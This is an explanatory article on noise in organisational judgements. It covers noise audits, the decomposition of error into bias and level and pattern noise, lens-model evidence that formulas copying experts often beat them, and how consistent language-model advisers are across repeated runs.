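# Noise in organisational decisions, and when AI advisers are more reliable than people

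## What noise is and how an organisation can measure it

Noise is unwanted variation in judgements of the same case. For example, two underwriters at one insurer may quote different premiums for the same application, or two interviewers may disagree about hiring the same candidate. Noise differs from bias, the better-known kind of error, which is the average error of a set of judgements and shifts them in one direction. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the strategy professor Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the term among managers with their book *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment* (2021), but psychologists had studied the problem since the 1950s, mostly under the names inconsistency and disagreement. Organisations now ask AI systems for advice on many of the same decisions, and they need to measure noise to tell whether that advice is more consistent than the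 judgements of the people who receive it.

### An audit at an insurance company

Kahneman came to the subject through work for an insurance company. The company wrote cases like those its staff handled every day, and its underwriters, who decide what premium to charge, each set a price for them. Claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out, each valued the same set of claims. In a December 2018 interview excerpted on the blog Conversable Economist, Kahneman recalls about 50 underwriters pricing fraud cover for financial firms. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem With 'Noise'* puts the number at 48 and dates the exercise to 2015.

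One measure of disagreement is the difference between two randomly chosen underwriters' premiums, divided by the average of the two. The median difference was 55% for the underwriters and 43% for the adjusters, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021). Quotes of $9,500 and $16,700 are typical by this measure, since they differ by $7,200, or 55% of their $13,100 average, though Insurance Thought Leadership mentions them as if they were one of the more extreme pairs. The company's executives had expected about 10%, which would mean quotes of $9,500 and $10,500. Kahneman and his co-authors put a similar question to 828 senior executives in a variety of industries, and the median answer was also 10%.

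Nobody in the company had known this, because a file normally goes to one underwriter and nobody sees the quote a colleague would have given. One senior executive estimated the yearly cost in underwriting at hundreds of millions of dollars, counting both the customers lost to high quotes and the losses on low ones.

Only the authors have described this audit, and their figures have changed. In 2018 Kahneman gave 50% for the underwriters and 58% for the people who assess claims; the book gives 55% and 43%. Outsiders don't have the data to find out why the second figure fell. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony describes a similar exercise at an investment firm, where analysts valued one company from the same accounts and any two of them differed by 44% on average. That figure also rests on the authors' word. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight,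 but the gap between 10% and roughly 50% is harder to dismiss.

### One case, many possible answers

A customer's premium depends on who handles the file and perhaps on how that person's morning is going, so the same file can produce different premiums. The decision process is stochastic, meaning that the output for a given case is a draw from a probability distribution. The company sees only one draw per case and mistakes it for the company's view.

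Nobody can therefore find noise in a single judgement. Kahneman told Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, that it makes no sense to blame noise for the error in one decision, because noise is a property of a set of judgements. By contrast, people can explain a single biased decision by saying what caused the bias. One-off decisions such as acquisitions, which Sibony describes as repeated decisions that happen only once, are still draws from a distribution, so they contain noise even though nobody can measure it.

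In WBUR's *How To Cut Through The 'Noise' That Hinders Human Judgment* (2021), Sibony uses a bathroom scale to distinguish bias from noise. The scale is biased if its readings are a pound too low on average, and noisy if it shows three different numbers when its owner steps on it three times in a row. The example also helps separate consistency from accuracy, which people tend to confuse. Consistency means giving the same answer to the same case again, while accuracy means being close to the true value or the later outcome. A scale that always reads one pound too low is perfectly consistent but slightly inaccurate, and its owner can correct the reading by adding a pound.

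Psychologists use "reliability" to mean only consistency. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, a review of the medical literature, discusses noise in terms of intra-rater reliability (one person over time) and inter-rater reliability (different people). The everyday meaning is broader and more useful to a manager. In that sense, reliability is how far one can count on a judgement each time, which depends on whether it is consistent and accurate and whether one can foresee where it will fail. Suppose one adviser is right 95% of the time but could err on any applicant, while another is right 93% of the time and errs only on foreign applicants. The second may well be more reliable, because a manager can send the foreign applicants to somebody else.

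If two doctors give one patient two different diagnoses, at least one of them is wrong, so noise implies error. But *Assessing judges' use and awareness of cognitive heuristic decision-making*, a study of the judiciary, repeats a warning from Kahneman and his co-authors that a lack of noise does not imply a lack of error. For example, ten underwriters can agree on a ruinous price. Kahneman also said that a lot of noise sets a ceiling on accuracy, in a conversation with the MIT professor Erik Brynjolfsson that Relihan reports in *Should algorithms be in the driver's seat?*

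The same limit applies to agreement between people. *“Noise” and Social Judgment Theory* (Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021) gives a formula from a school of psychology that models how individuals weigh evidence. The correlation between two people's judgements is roughly the match between their underlying policies multiplied by the consistency of each person. If two people weigh everything identically, and each follows that shared policy with a consistency of 0.7, their judgements will correlate at only 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so they will appear to a colleague to disagree.

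### Two measures of agreement

Percentage differences work for prices, but many judgements sort cases into categories. For these, the raw rate of agreement overstates how consistent the judges are when one answer is common. Suppose two managers each sort the same 100 job applications, and each rejects 80 and invites 20. They agree on 84 of them, 72 rejections and 12 invitations. If they had chosen at random in the same proportions, they would have agreed on 68 on average (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). A measure called kappa corrects for this by dividing the managers' improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible: (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A kappa of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 means complete agreement.

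Raters agree by chance less often when there are more categories. In *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026), a study of people who seek advice from chatbots, two human annotators sorted 100 prompts into seven topics. They agreed on 76%, for a kappa of 0.72. A language model that sorted the same prompts agreed with each annotator on 67%, for a kappa of about 0.61. After correcting for chance, the model's 67% is better agreement than the managers' 84%.

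Often a manager only needs to put options in order. Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings match, with 1 meaning the same order, 0 no relation, and −1 the exact reverse. Suppose one interviewer ranks five candidates A, B, C, D, E, and another ranks them B, A, C, E, D. Four candidates differ by one place each, so the squared differences add up to 4, and the usual formula gives 1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × 24) = 0.8. Rank correlation doesn't detect differences in how high or low interviewers score overall. An interviewer who scores every candidate ten points below a colleague, but in the same order, gets a perfect 1, even though those ten points can affect who is hired if the company hires everyone above a fixed score.

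### What counts as an AI adviser

An AI adviser is an AI system that gives an estimate, a ranking or a recommendation which a person may accept or reject. Insurance Thought Leadership describes an adviser for the insurer's problem, in which software proposes a range for each premium and the underwriter still chooses the premium. Some of the underwriters' noise remains, because people differ in when they follow advice. Having the software issue the quotes by itself would remove that noise.

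An AI adviser can be a predictive model or a language model. A predictive model is a formula or trained program that calculates a score from a fixed set of inputs, such as a credit score from income and payment history. A language model produces text, so it can advise on a case described in words.

The difference matters for the claim, common in the literature on noise, that algorithms eliminate it. Sunstein (2022) makes this claim in *Governing by Algorithm?*, and Kahneman has said much the same. Sibony adds that the machine gives the same judgements as long as the algorithm does not change. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the book in the *Michigan Law Review*, objects that the book lumps machine learning together with old-fashioned programming, in which a programmer writes the rules. In machine learning the computer derives the rules from examples,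 so the programmer may not know what they are. That is a fair point about where the rules come from and what biases they may contain, but it does not make a finished predictive model noisy, because the same inputs still return the same score until somebody retrains it.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes labels from a language model as probabilistic and dependent on context, and recommends treating the model like a human coder whose work needs checking. The paper adds that a model with 95% accuracy can still distort a study's conclusions if its errors correlate with what is being studied. To know how noisy a language model's advice is, an organisation has to measure the noise, as it would with its staff.

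### Bias, noise and what noise consists of

Three underwriters price three policies. The figures are in thousands of dollars.

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwriter 1 | 8 | 8 | 11 | 9 |
| Underwriter 2 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Underwriter 3 | 8 | 11 | 14 | 11 |
| Average | 8 | 10 | 12 | 10 |

Start with policy B, and suppose that the right price turns out to be 9. The errors are −1, +2 and +2. Their squares average (1 + 4 + 4) / 3 = 3, and this is the mean squared error, the standard statistical measure of inaccuracy. The three prices average 10, so the bias is 1. Their variance, the average squared distance from that average of 10, is (4 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 2, and this is noise squared. The total is 3 again:

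mean squared error = bias² + noise²

This always works because any one error is the difference between the judgement and the group's average plus the difference between that average and the truth. Squaring this sum and averaging over the group removes the cross term, since differences from an average add up to zero. Kahneman calls the equation trivial and extremely important, because it shows that noise adds to error in the same way as bias. If all three underwriters had settled on 10 for policy B, they would all have been wrong, but the mean squared error would have dropped from 3 to 1.

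Measuring the disagreement alone doesn't require knowing the right price. The variance of the prices within a policy is 0 for A, 2 for B and 2 for C, which averages 1.33. The square root, about $1,150, is the system noise, which is how far a price typically lies from the average price for that policy because of which underwriter happened to handle it.

Some of this is level noise, the variation that arises because some judges are on average higher or stricter than others. The underwriters' own averages are 9, 10 and 11, and the variance of those is 0.67. The rest is pattern noise, which arises because judges react differently to particular cases, beyond their differences in level. Underwriter 1 prices 1 below the group in general, and policy B averages 10, so one would expect a price of 9. Underwriter 1 said 8, a departure of −1. Across the table the nine departures are 1, −1, 0 for the first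 underwriter, 0, 1, −1 for the second and −1, 0, 1 for the third. Their squares average 6/9, or 0.67. Hence

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

which in this case is 1.33 = 0.67 + 0.67, allowing for rounding. *Precision in the Face of Noise*, a paper that applies the book to radiation oncology, has a clinical version. One oncologist who regularly marks out a larger area for treatment than a colleague adds level noise, and oncologists who differ over particular kinds of tumour add pattern noise.

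A manager who knew only the three averages might tell underwriter 1 to add $1,000 to every quote and underwriter 3 to take $1,000 off. That would remove the level noise. But all three had agreed on policy A, and their prices for it would now be $9,000, $8,000 and $7,000. The pattern noise would also remain, and Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein believe it is usually the larger of the two. Econlib quotes them as saying that noise comes mostly from how different judges deal with particular cases.

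Pattern noise has two sources. One is stable pattern noise, which comes from a judge's lasting opinions about particular kinds of case. Underwriter 1, for example, may have a settled view that businesses like the one in policy B are safe, and would price the policy at 8 every time. The other is occasion noise, which is variation in one judge's answers to the same case at different times. Underwriter 1 may have been in a hurry that day, for instance. We can't separate the two sources from the table because it has only one price from each person for each policy.

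Only a second round of pricing can separate occasion noise from the stable part. Suppose the underwriters price the same three policies again a month later without recognising them, and six of the nine prices stay the same while three change by 1. The average squared change is 3/9 = 0.33. Both the old and the new prices contain occasion noise, so half of that, about 0.17, is the estimate of occasion noise squared. That leaves roughly 0.50 of the 0.67 as stable. The split is crude with so few prices, because occasion noise also affects an underwriter's average when it covers only three policies.

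People often give quite different answers when they judge the same case twice. Collins, in online notes on decision-making, cites pathologists who rated the severity of the same biopsies twice; their two sets of ratings correlated at 0.63. Programmers who estimated the same software projects twice gave figures that differed by a median of 71%. Their first and second estimates still correlated at 0.7, so a fairly high correlation does not rule out large differences between individual estimates.

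The causes of occasion noise are less certain. Kahneman points to mood, meals, heat and the time of day, but *Signal failure*, Prospect's 2021 review of the book, warns that other experts have challenged some of the studies behind such claims, including one about judges. Kahneman and his co-authors regard occasion noise as the smaller part of pattern noise.

### How to run a noise audit

In a noise audit, several people independently judge the same cases so that the organisation can measure how much they disagree. The approximate steps below combine the procedure in the book's appendix, which The Uncertainty Project's *Noise Audit* summarises, with practical details from interviews with Kahneman and Sibony. They also include the second round needed to measure occasion noise.

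1. Pick a job in which people are supposed to be interchangeable, so that a customer, patient or applicant could land with any of them. Emergency-room doctors qualify, and so do underwriters.
2. Form a team that includes experts in the subject, and have it write realistic cases. There should be several, because one case cannot show whether a high price comes from a strict judge or from a judge who dislikes that particular case.
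3. Ask the executives beforehand how much difference they expect. Without that number on paper, people find it easy to say afterwards that they knew all along.
4. Have everyone judge every case alone and give a precise answer, such as an amount in dollars.
5. Bring some cases back later in disguise. For a study of professors' salaries in the 1970s, which Doherty and colleagues describe, 42 members of a university's staff assigned salaries to 175 written profiles, and 25 of the profiles were repeats.
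6. Compute the variance within each case, and split it into level and pattern as in the table above.

Ordinary office habits interfere with the fourth step. Kahneman observes that a case conference, in which colleagues meet to discuss one file, would be an ideal noise audit if everybody wrote down a judgement first. Usually, though, one person prepares the case and the others converge on that person's view. Sibony says that if the boss speaks first, the others move towards the boss's answer.

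An organisation can run the audit without knowing the correct answers. An error is a judgement minus the true value, and the true value of a given case is the same for everyone, so the errors vary exactly as much as the judgements do. This helps insurers and employers, who may wait years to learn whether they were right and often never find out. However, the audit does not measure bias. If every underwriter in the table had quoted half the proper premium, the measured noise would have been small, but the company would have kept losing money.

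Sibony is explicit that a noise audit measures noise and does not reduce it. Kahneman says that executives are typically surprised by the result and agree that they ought to act, but then mostly do nothing.

*A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* has since applied the division into level and pattern noise to the people who label test questions for AI systems. It found appreciable noise in both question sets it examined, enough to change the measured performance of people and of systems like ChatGPT, often by statistically significant margins. Measured human performance on such a test therefore depends partly on who labelled the questions.

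### What critics say

Doherty and colleagues welcome the book but reject one of its central terms, stable pattern noise. They call it a judgement policy instead, meaning the consistent part of how a person judges, which reflects that person's goals, values, training and experience. Two people with different policies may have an honest difference of opinion, and averaging their judgements destroys the evidence of what they differ about.

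Their best example is the US agency that enforces safety rules for trucking companies. Its investigators were setting different fines for identical violations, depending on the region and the investigator. In 2005 the agency gathered investigators from across the country and had them judge the same cases independently, much as in a noise audit. The organisers also worked out from each person's answers how much weight that person gave to criteria such as culpability and previous conduct. The investigators had not known how much they disagreed or what weights they were using. After several rounds of discussing their differences, they agreed on a common model, which the agency put on every investigator's laptop.

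*Noise* replies that its definition covers only unwanted variation. Kahneman says that an organisation deciding in its own name wants its decisions to be consistent, whereas nobody wants all film reviewers to be identical. The *Michigan Law Review* piece argues that this reply is too easy, because defining noise as unwanted already settles which differences are bad. It asks why a lenient judge should count as noisy when an average one does not.

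The critics are right that no calculation can settle which differences in judgment an organisation should tolerate. The variance is the same whether those differences come from carelessness or conviction, so somebody with authority has to decide. This is not very hard in the insurer's case, because a customer gains nothing from a price that depends on which employee was free that day, but it took a series of meetings for the trucking fines.

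Another criticism is that the error equation requires a true value, which some judgements lack. Prospect's reviewer points out that the book itself concedes that the equation does not apply to evaluative judgements, and criminal sentences, one of the book's main examples, appear to be evaluative. The reviewer grants that unequal sentences are unfair. Noise in such fields can therefore still be criticised as unequal treatment, but the error equation does not strengthen that criticism.

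Prospect also points out that the equation treats an error of $1,000 too much as equal to an error of $1,000 too little, although in practice the two seldom do equal harm. The book gives the example of an elevator company, where an engineer who underestimates the maximum load wastes some money, and one who overestimates it may kill people. In such cases, persuading everybody to agree on a figure that is wrong in the more harmful direction can be worse than leaving them to disagree. An insurer can still use the audit to measure how far apart its people's figures are, but to learn what the disagreement costs, it has to work out the costs of overcharging and undercharging separately.

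Written cases also leave out context, and professionals often insist that their skill lies in noticing what is missing. Judges have resisted uniform sentencing by arguing that only a person who knows all the circumstances can do justice. Kahneman answers, in Issues in Science and Technology's *Try to Design an Approach to Making a Judgment*, that some facts are deal-breakers and any sensible system must make room for them. But people tend to give improper weight to minor details, and more information can make a judgement worse.

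That addresses the professionals' pride better than it addresses the worry about method. Social Science Space rightly counts fingerprint examiners as noisy if they change their verdict on the same print with no new information, but not if they have learned something more about the case. An audit based on paper cases could overstate or understate noise, because the extra facts available in real work might bring two underwriters' quotes closer together or move them further apart. A company that doubts its audit could send a sample of live files to two underwriters, neither of whom knows about the other, and compare the quotes.

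A retired psychology professor objected in a letter to Issues in Science and Technology (*Understanding Noise in Human Judgments*) that variability protects a species, as mixed planting protects a forest from a single disease. Kahneman had addressed this argument in 2018, saying that random variation is useful when some process selects the best variants, but only harmful otherwise. An insurer that never compares two quotes for the same risk has no such process, so it doesn't benefit from the variation.

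The remedies for noise have less evidence behind them than the methods for measuring it. Kahneman called the book premature and said that a fair amount of "decision hygiene", its name for procedures meant to reduce noise, was speculative and untested. The economist Arnold Kling, reviewing the book for Econlib, thinks it also overlooks quality-control engineers in manufacturing, who had fought unwanted variation longest and had found it worthwhile to intervene early in a process. For a lender, Kling says, this would mean spending on better data and better analysis of who defaults before spending on training for loan officers, and then letting computers do the underwriting.

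## Why a consistent rule can beat the expert it copies

A formula has no occasion noise, though that alone doesn't make it accurate. But in the 1960s psychologists noticed that when they wrote down an expert's way of judging as a formula, the formula often predicted outcomes better than the expert did, even though it contained only what the expert already knew.

### The lens model

The explanation comes from the lens model, a description of judgement that the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed in the 1950s. Suppose a loan officer has to judge which firms will go bankrupt, using cues such as a firm's debts, cash and profits. The officer gives each cue some weight, and is accurate to the extent that these weights match how strongly each cue predicts bankruptcy.

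To measure this, a researcher asks the officer to judge many firms and fits a linear regression to the answers. The regression finds the weights which, multiplied by the cues and added up, come closest to what the officer said. A second regression does the same for what actually happened to the firms. The lens model equation then splits the officer's accuracy into parts:

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

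- r is accuracy, the correlation between the officer's judgements and the outcomes.
- G is the match between the two formulas, the correlation between their predictions. It is 1 if the officer weights the cues in the right proportions.
- Re is the predictability of the outcome, or how closely the best linear formula can track it from these cues.
- Rs is the officer's consistency, or how closely the judgements follow the officer's own formula.
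- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive if the officer tends to depart from the usual policy in the right direction, for example because of a fact that is not among the cues.

The two square roots measure how much each formula leaves unexplained.

Suppose that G = 0.9, Re = 0.7 and Rs = 0.7, and that the officer knows nothing beyond the cues, so C = 0. The officer's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.44. A formula that copies the officer's weights has the same G and Re. Only Rs differs, because the formula applies those weights the same way every time. Its Rs is 1, which raises accuracy to 0.9 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.63.

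If C = 0.5 instead, the second half of the equation adds 0.5 × 0.71 × 0.71, or about 0.26, and the officer scores 0.70. The officer now beats the formula by knowing something that the cues omit. With the other values unchanged, the two score the same when C is about 0.37.

Rs measures how closely a linear formula reproduces an officer's judgments, so even a perfectly consistent officer can have an Rs below 1. For example, a linear formula can't exactly reproduce the judgments of an officer who always refuses firms with little cash, however good their other figures. If that rule is a good one, it raises C.

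Such a formula also removes only one person's inconsistency. Two officers with different settled opinions would have different formulas, and a firm's score would still depend on whose formula the bank applied. To remove that pattern noise too, the bank has to choose one formula for all its officers.

### Formulas against clinicians

The psychologist Paul Meehl started this line of research with a 1954 book that reviewed roughly 20 studies comparing clinicians' predictions with those of a statistical formula. The formula was at least as accurate in every study. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) compares two ways of combining data. The clinical way is to think the case over informally, sometimes with colleagues, and the mechanical way is to apply an explicit procedure such as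 an equation.

William Grove and colleagues later compared clinicians' predictions with mechanical ones across 136 studies in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000). Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. It did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In many of the rest, the two were about equally accurate. This result is more modest than the slogan that formulas beat experts, but when the two are equally accurate, the formula is still preferable if it costs less to run.

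Besides being consistent, most of these formulas had better weights than the experts, because statisticians had fitted them to known outcomes. Measuring the effect of consistency alone requires a formula that takes its weights from the expert.

### Copying the judge

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) compared clinical psychologists with formulas that copied their judgments. Twenty-nine psychologists had used scores from a personality questionnaire to rate how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. The patients came from seven hospitals and clinics, which had already diagnosed them. Goldberg fitted a formula to each psychologist's ratings, using the questionnaire's 11 scores as inputs and no diagnoses.

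The typical psychologist's ratings correlated at 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical formula's at 0.31. The gain was small, but 86% of the formulas were more accurate than the psychologists they copied. When Goldberg built the formulas from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72% were still more accurate.

The lens model equation shows why the gain was so small. On average, G was 0.68, Re was 0.46 and Rs was 0.77. Inconsistency lowered the typical psychologist's accuracy by about 0.07, but C was 0.08, which raised it by about 0.05. The psychologists had some insight that the linear formulas missed, but not enough to make up for their inconsistency.

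A formula that Goldberg had earlier derived with the help of actual diagnoses scored 0.44, well above both. An organisation with good records of outcomes should therefore build its formula from them, and copy its experts only when it has none. Copying also preserves any mistake the experts share. If every loan officer at a bank overrates firms with impressive offices, a formula that copies them will too.

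Researchers call this replacement of judges with formulas that copy them "bootstrapping". Robyn Dawes questioned what it captured, and in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) he compared the copies with much cruder formulas. One kind used random weights and fixed only the direction of each cue, so that better test scores, for instance, always counted in a student's favour. Another put all cues on a common scale and gave them equal weight. The table gives average correlations with the outcome.

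| Task | Judges | Formulas copying the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judged by students at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades, judged by students at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
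| Values of ellipses in an experiment | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

The copies beat the experts in all five tasks, including the last, in which the experimenters had deliberately used a non-linear rule to set the values. But random weights did about as well as the copies, and equal weights did better, so the copies' success did not depend on the experts' particular weights. The experts had contributed the choice of cues and the knowledge of whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. Dawes concludes that one has to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add", and that people are good at choosing the variables but bad at adding them up.

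Dawes also describes a medical study in which expert doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. Their overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived. A regression on the features they had coded did predict survival, so the doctors had seen the relevant evidence but combined it badly.

Equal weights also beat fitted weights in three of the four tasks that allow the comparison. Regression weights are unstable in small samples, and Dawes suggests having 15 or 20 cases for each cue before trusting them. A firm that has only ever hired 40 people would probably rank job applicants better by adding up five sensible scores than by fitting weights to them.

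Dawes knew of one published exception, from banking. Robert Libby had asked 43 loan officers to say which of 60 firms had gone bankrupt within three years, given five financial ratios for each. The officers averaged 74% correct and the formulas that copied them 72%. When Goldberg reanalysed the data after correcting for the skewed distributions of some ratios, 72% of the formulas beat the officers they copied, so the exception depends on whether that correction is made. Both the officers and the formulas did worse than the ratio of assets to liabilities alone, which classified 80% of the firms correctly.

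### Experts and novices

A much larger body of evidence confirms the general pattern. In *Determinants of linear judgment* (2007), Karelaia and Hogarth collected lens model statistics for 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers, based on almost 320,000 judgements. The journal version, published under the same title in 2008, covers 249 tasks from 86 papers. In the 2007 data, people's judgements had an average correlation of 0.55 with the outcome, compared with an estimated 0.64 for formulas that copied them. Average consistency was 0.80, and C was only 0.05.

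The formulas' advantage was 0.11 over novices but 0.01 over experts. The experts were about as consistent as the novices, but they knew more that was not in the formula (their C was 0.17, against 0.03 for novices), and this nearly made up for their inconsistency. Only 27 of the tasks involved experts, so the 0.01 is a rough estimate, but a copy of an experienced underwriter may not do much better than the underwriter.

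The design of the studies also favoured the formulas. Many were laboratory tasks in which the experimenter supplied every cue, so people had no other information to use. Karelaia and Hogarth also set C to zero where a paper did not report it. When people had to find or assess the cues themselves, C rose from 0.03 to 0.13 and the formulas' advantage fell from 0.10 to 0.05. The formulas were also tested on the same cases used to fit them, which somewhat overstates their accuracy. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* adds that earlier meta-analyses did not properly correct for measurement error and similar flaws, which may have distorted their conclusions about when formulas help.

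Even with these objections, it is fairly clear that copying a judge works best when the outcome can be predicted from the file, the judge is inconsistent and inexperienced, and the file contains everything relevant.

### Managers and their own average rule

Managers make many decisions that have no single outcome to predict, such as how much to produce next month. In *Consistency and Optimality in Managerial Decision Making* (1963), Edward Bowman applied the same idea to decisions of this kind, in production and employment planning. The usual approach was to model a factory's costs and calculate the best plan. Bowman instead estimated a rule from the decisions managers had already made, and tried this in half a dozen test cases.

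The theory is that experienced managers are about right on average but vary too much around that average. Suppose a factory should make 1,000 units a month, and its manager orders 1,200 after a good week of sales and 800 after a bad one. The average is correct, but the company pays for overtime in one month and idle staff in the next. If costs rise with the square of the error, as in the error equation, these swings cost as much as always ordering 200 too many. A rule that reproduces the manager's average response would avoid the swings.

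*Extensions of Bowman's Theory on Managerial Decision-Making* tested the theory at an electronics firm. When managers made their first production estimates, they had little information about future sales, and plans based on their average past behaviour performed considerably better than their actual plans. This fits the lens model. The managers had little private knowledge at that stage to justify departing from their own rule, so their departures were mostly noise.

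Bowman's rule assumes that the managers' decisions are good on average. If they have always carried too much stock, they will still carry too much when they follow the rule. The rule is also based on past conditions, so a factory that has since halved its delivery times needs a new one.

### How much noise costs a forecaster

The lens model treats departures from a person's policy as the problem. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) ask more broadly why some forecasters are better than others. They distinguish three possible reasons: less bias, more information and less noise. Information is variation in the forecasts that correlates with the outcome, and noise is variation that doesn't.

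Their example is a game in which somebody flips a fair coin twice and a forecaster gives the probability of two heads. A forecaster who knows only the first flip should say 0 after tails and 50% after heads. All the variation in these forecasts is information. Now suppose the forecaster hears the results of two flips without realising that one has nothing to do with the game. The forecaster says 100% if both are heads and 0 otherwise. The average forecast is still the correct 25%, so there is no bias. But the variance of the forecasts is 0.1875, of which only 0.0625 is information and 0.125 is noise.

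The first forecaster's mean squared error is 0.125. The noisy forecaster has the same useful information but an error of 0.25, twice as large. The noisy forecaster would do better to ignore the flips and say 25% every time, which would give an error of 0.1875.

Satopää and colleagues applied this division to a four-year series of forecasting tournaments about world politics, sponsored by the US intelligence community. The organisers had tried to improve forecasts by training people in probabilistic reasoning, putting them in teams, and tracking the most talented. All three methods worked mainly by reducing noise, even the training, which was meant to reduce bias. According to Entropic Thoughts' *Forecasting Accuracy*, a summary of the paper, training reduced noise a little and teams reduced it a lot, and teams also gained some information in the short term.

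This is good evidence that noise matters in a field where people tend to blame errors on bias or ignorance. But Satopää and colleagues define noise more broadly than a noise audit does, so the evidence does not show that consistency alone would have produced the same gains. A forecaster who always takes an irrelevant poll seriously is consistent, yet the variation this adds to the forecasts counts as noise in their model. A formula can also be noisy in this sense if it uses irrelevant cues.

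### When to trust the expert

Daniel Kahneman had studied the errors of intuition for decades, while the psychologist Gary Klein had studied professionals such as firefighters, whose intuition often works. After several years of trying to settle their differences, they agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough for cues to predict outcomes, and the expert must have had the opportunity to learn those regularities, which normally requires prompt and clear feedback.

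An intensive care nurse may learn within hours whether a worrying patient got worse. An underwriter may wait years to learn whether a price was right, and by then hardly remembers the file. Long experience therefore probably does more to improve the nurse's judgment than the underwriter's.

The lens model studies partly support these conditions. In field studies, people were more consistent where outcomes were more predictable, with a correlation of 0.52. People also improved with practice. But Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that just learning the outcome of each judgement helped. Information about the task, such as how strongly each cue was related to the outcome, did help. A bank that wants better loan officers should probably show them which ratios have predicted default across thousands of loans, as well as which of their own borrowers defaulted.

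Feedback can also mislead. Dawes gives the example of a waiter who expects a poor tip from certain customers, serves them less attentively and then gets one. A lender has a similar problem, because applicants it refuses never get the chance to show they would have repaid. A loan officer can go through a whole career without discovering those mistakes.

Even when a formula is generally better than an expert, a rare fact can justify overriding it. Meehl's example is a formula that predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema tonight. It may work well, but anyone who hears that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore its prediction. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to appear in the data, even though their effect is obvious. In lending, the equivalent might be an applicant with excellent accounts whose only factory was uninsured and burned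 down yesterday.

It is hard to tell such facts from ordinary hunches. Suppose a formula makes yes-or-no predictions and is right 80% of the time. Reversing its predictions reduces errors only if it is wrong in more than half of the cases the officer picks out. It is almost certainly wrong in the case of the burned factory. But if the officer merely found ten applicants evasive, and evasiveness has no bearing on whether they repay, reversing the predictions for those ten would correct about two errors and create about eight.

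The bank should therefore depart from the formula only for a fact that somebody can check and whose effect on the outcome few people would dispute. If the same kind of fact keeps turning up, the bank can record it for every applicant and add it to the formula as another cue.

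## How consistent AI advisers are

A language model may recommend approving a loan application the first time it reads it and refusing it the second, which a credit formula would not do. The same inconsistency in a loan officer is called occasion noise, and the bank can measure both by submitting the case again. This is easier with a model, which normally has no memory of the case, than with a person, who may recognise it.

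### Sampling and rounding

A language model produces text one word, or part of a word, at a time. At each step it calculates how probable each possible next word is, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. If "approve" has a probability of 0.6 and "refuse" 0.4, the advice will differ from run to run. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable word.

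Much of the research on this variation concerns "judges", which are models that compare or grade texts. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, choose the better of two answers to each of 29 tasks, 50 times per task. On average, a model gave its most frequent verdict on a task 86% of the time. The average was 97% on 14 of the tasks and 76% on the other 15.

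On these figures, two runs picked at random would agree roughly 79% of the time, which is less than 86% because either run can be the exception. However, the test was hard because Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality. Yagubyan also shuffled their order between trials, so some of the changes may come from order rather than sampling.

Setting the temperature to zero reduced the share of unusual verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The remaining variation probably comes from rounding. Computers round the results of long sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and the order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. This usually makes no difference, but when two words are almost equally probable, it can change which one the model picks, and that can change the rest of the answer.

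A company that runs an open model on its own machines can control some of these conditions, but the customer of a commercial service usually can't. Many reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, don't let the user set the temperature either, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026).

The other remedy is to ask several times and take the majority answer. In Yagubyan's data, a majority of 3 runs matched the 50-run verdict 90% of the time, and 11 runs raised that to 95%. On the harder half of the tasks, it took 15 runs to reach 90%. If the vote is split, such as six to four in ten runs, the case is a good one to give to a person.

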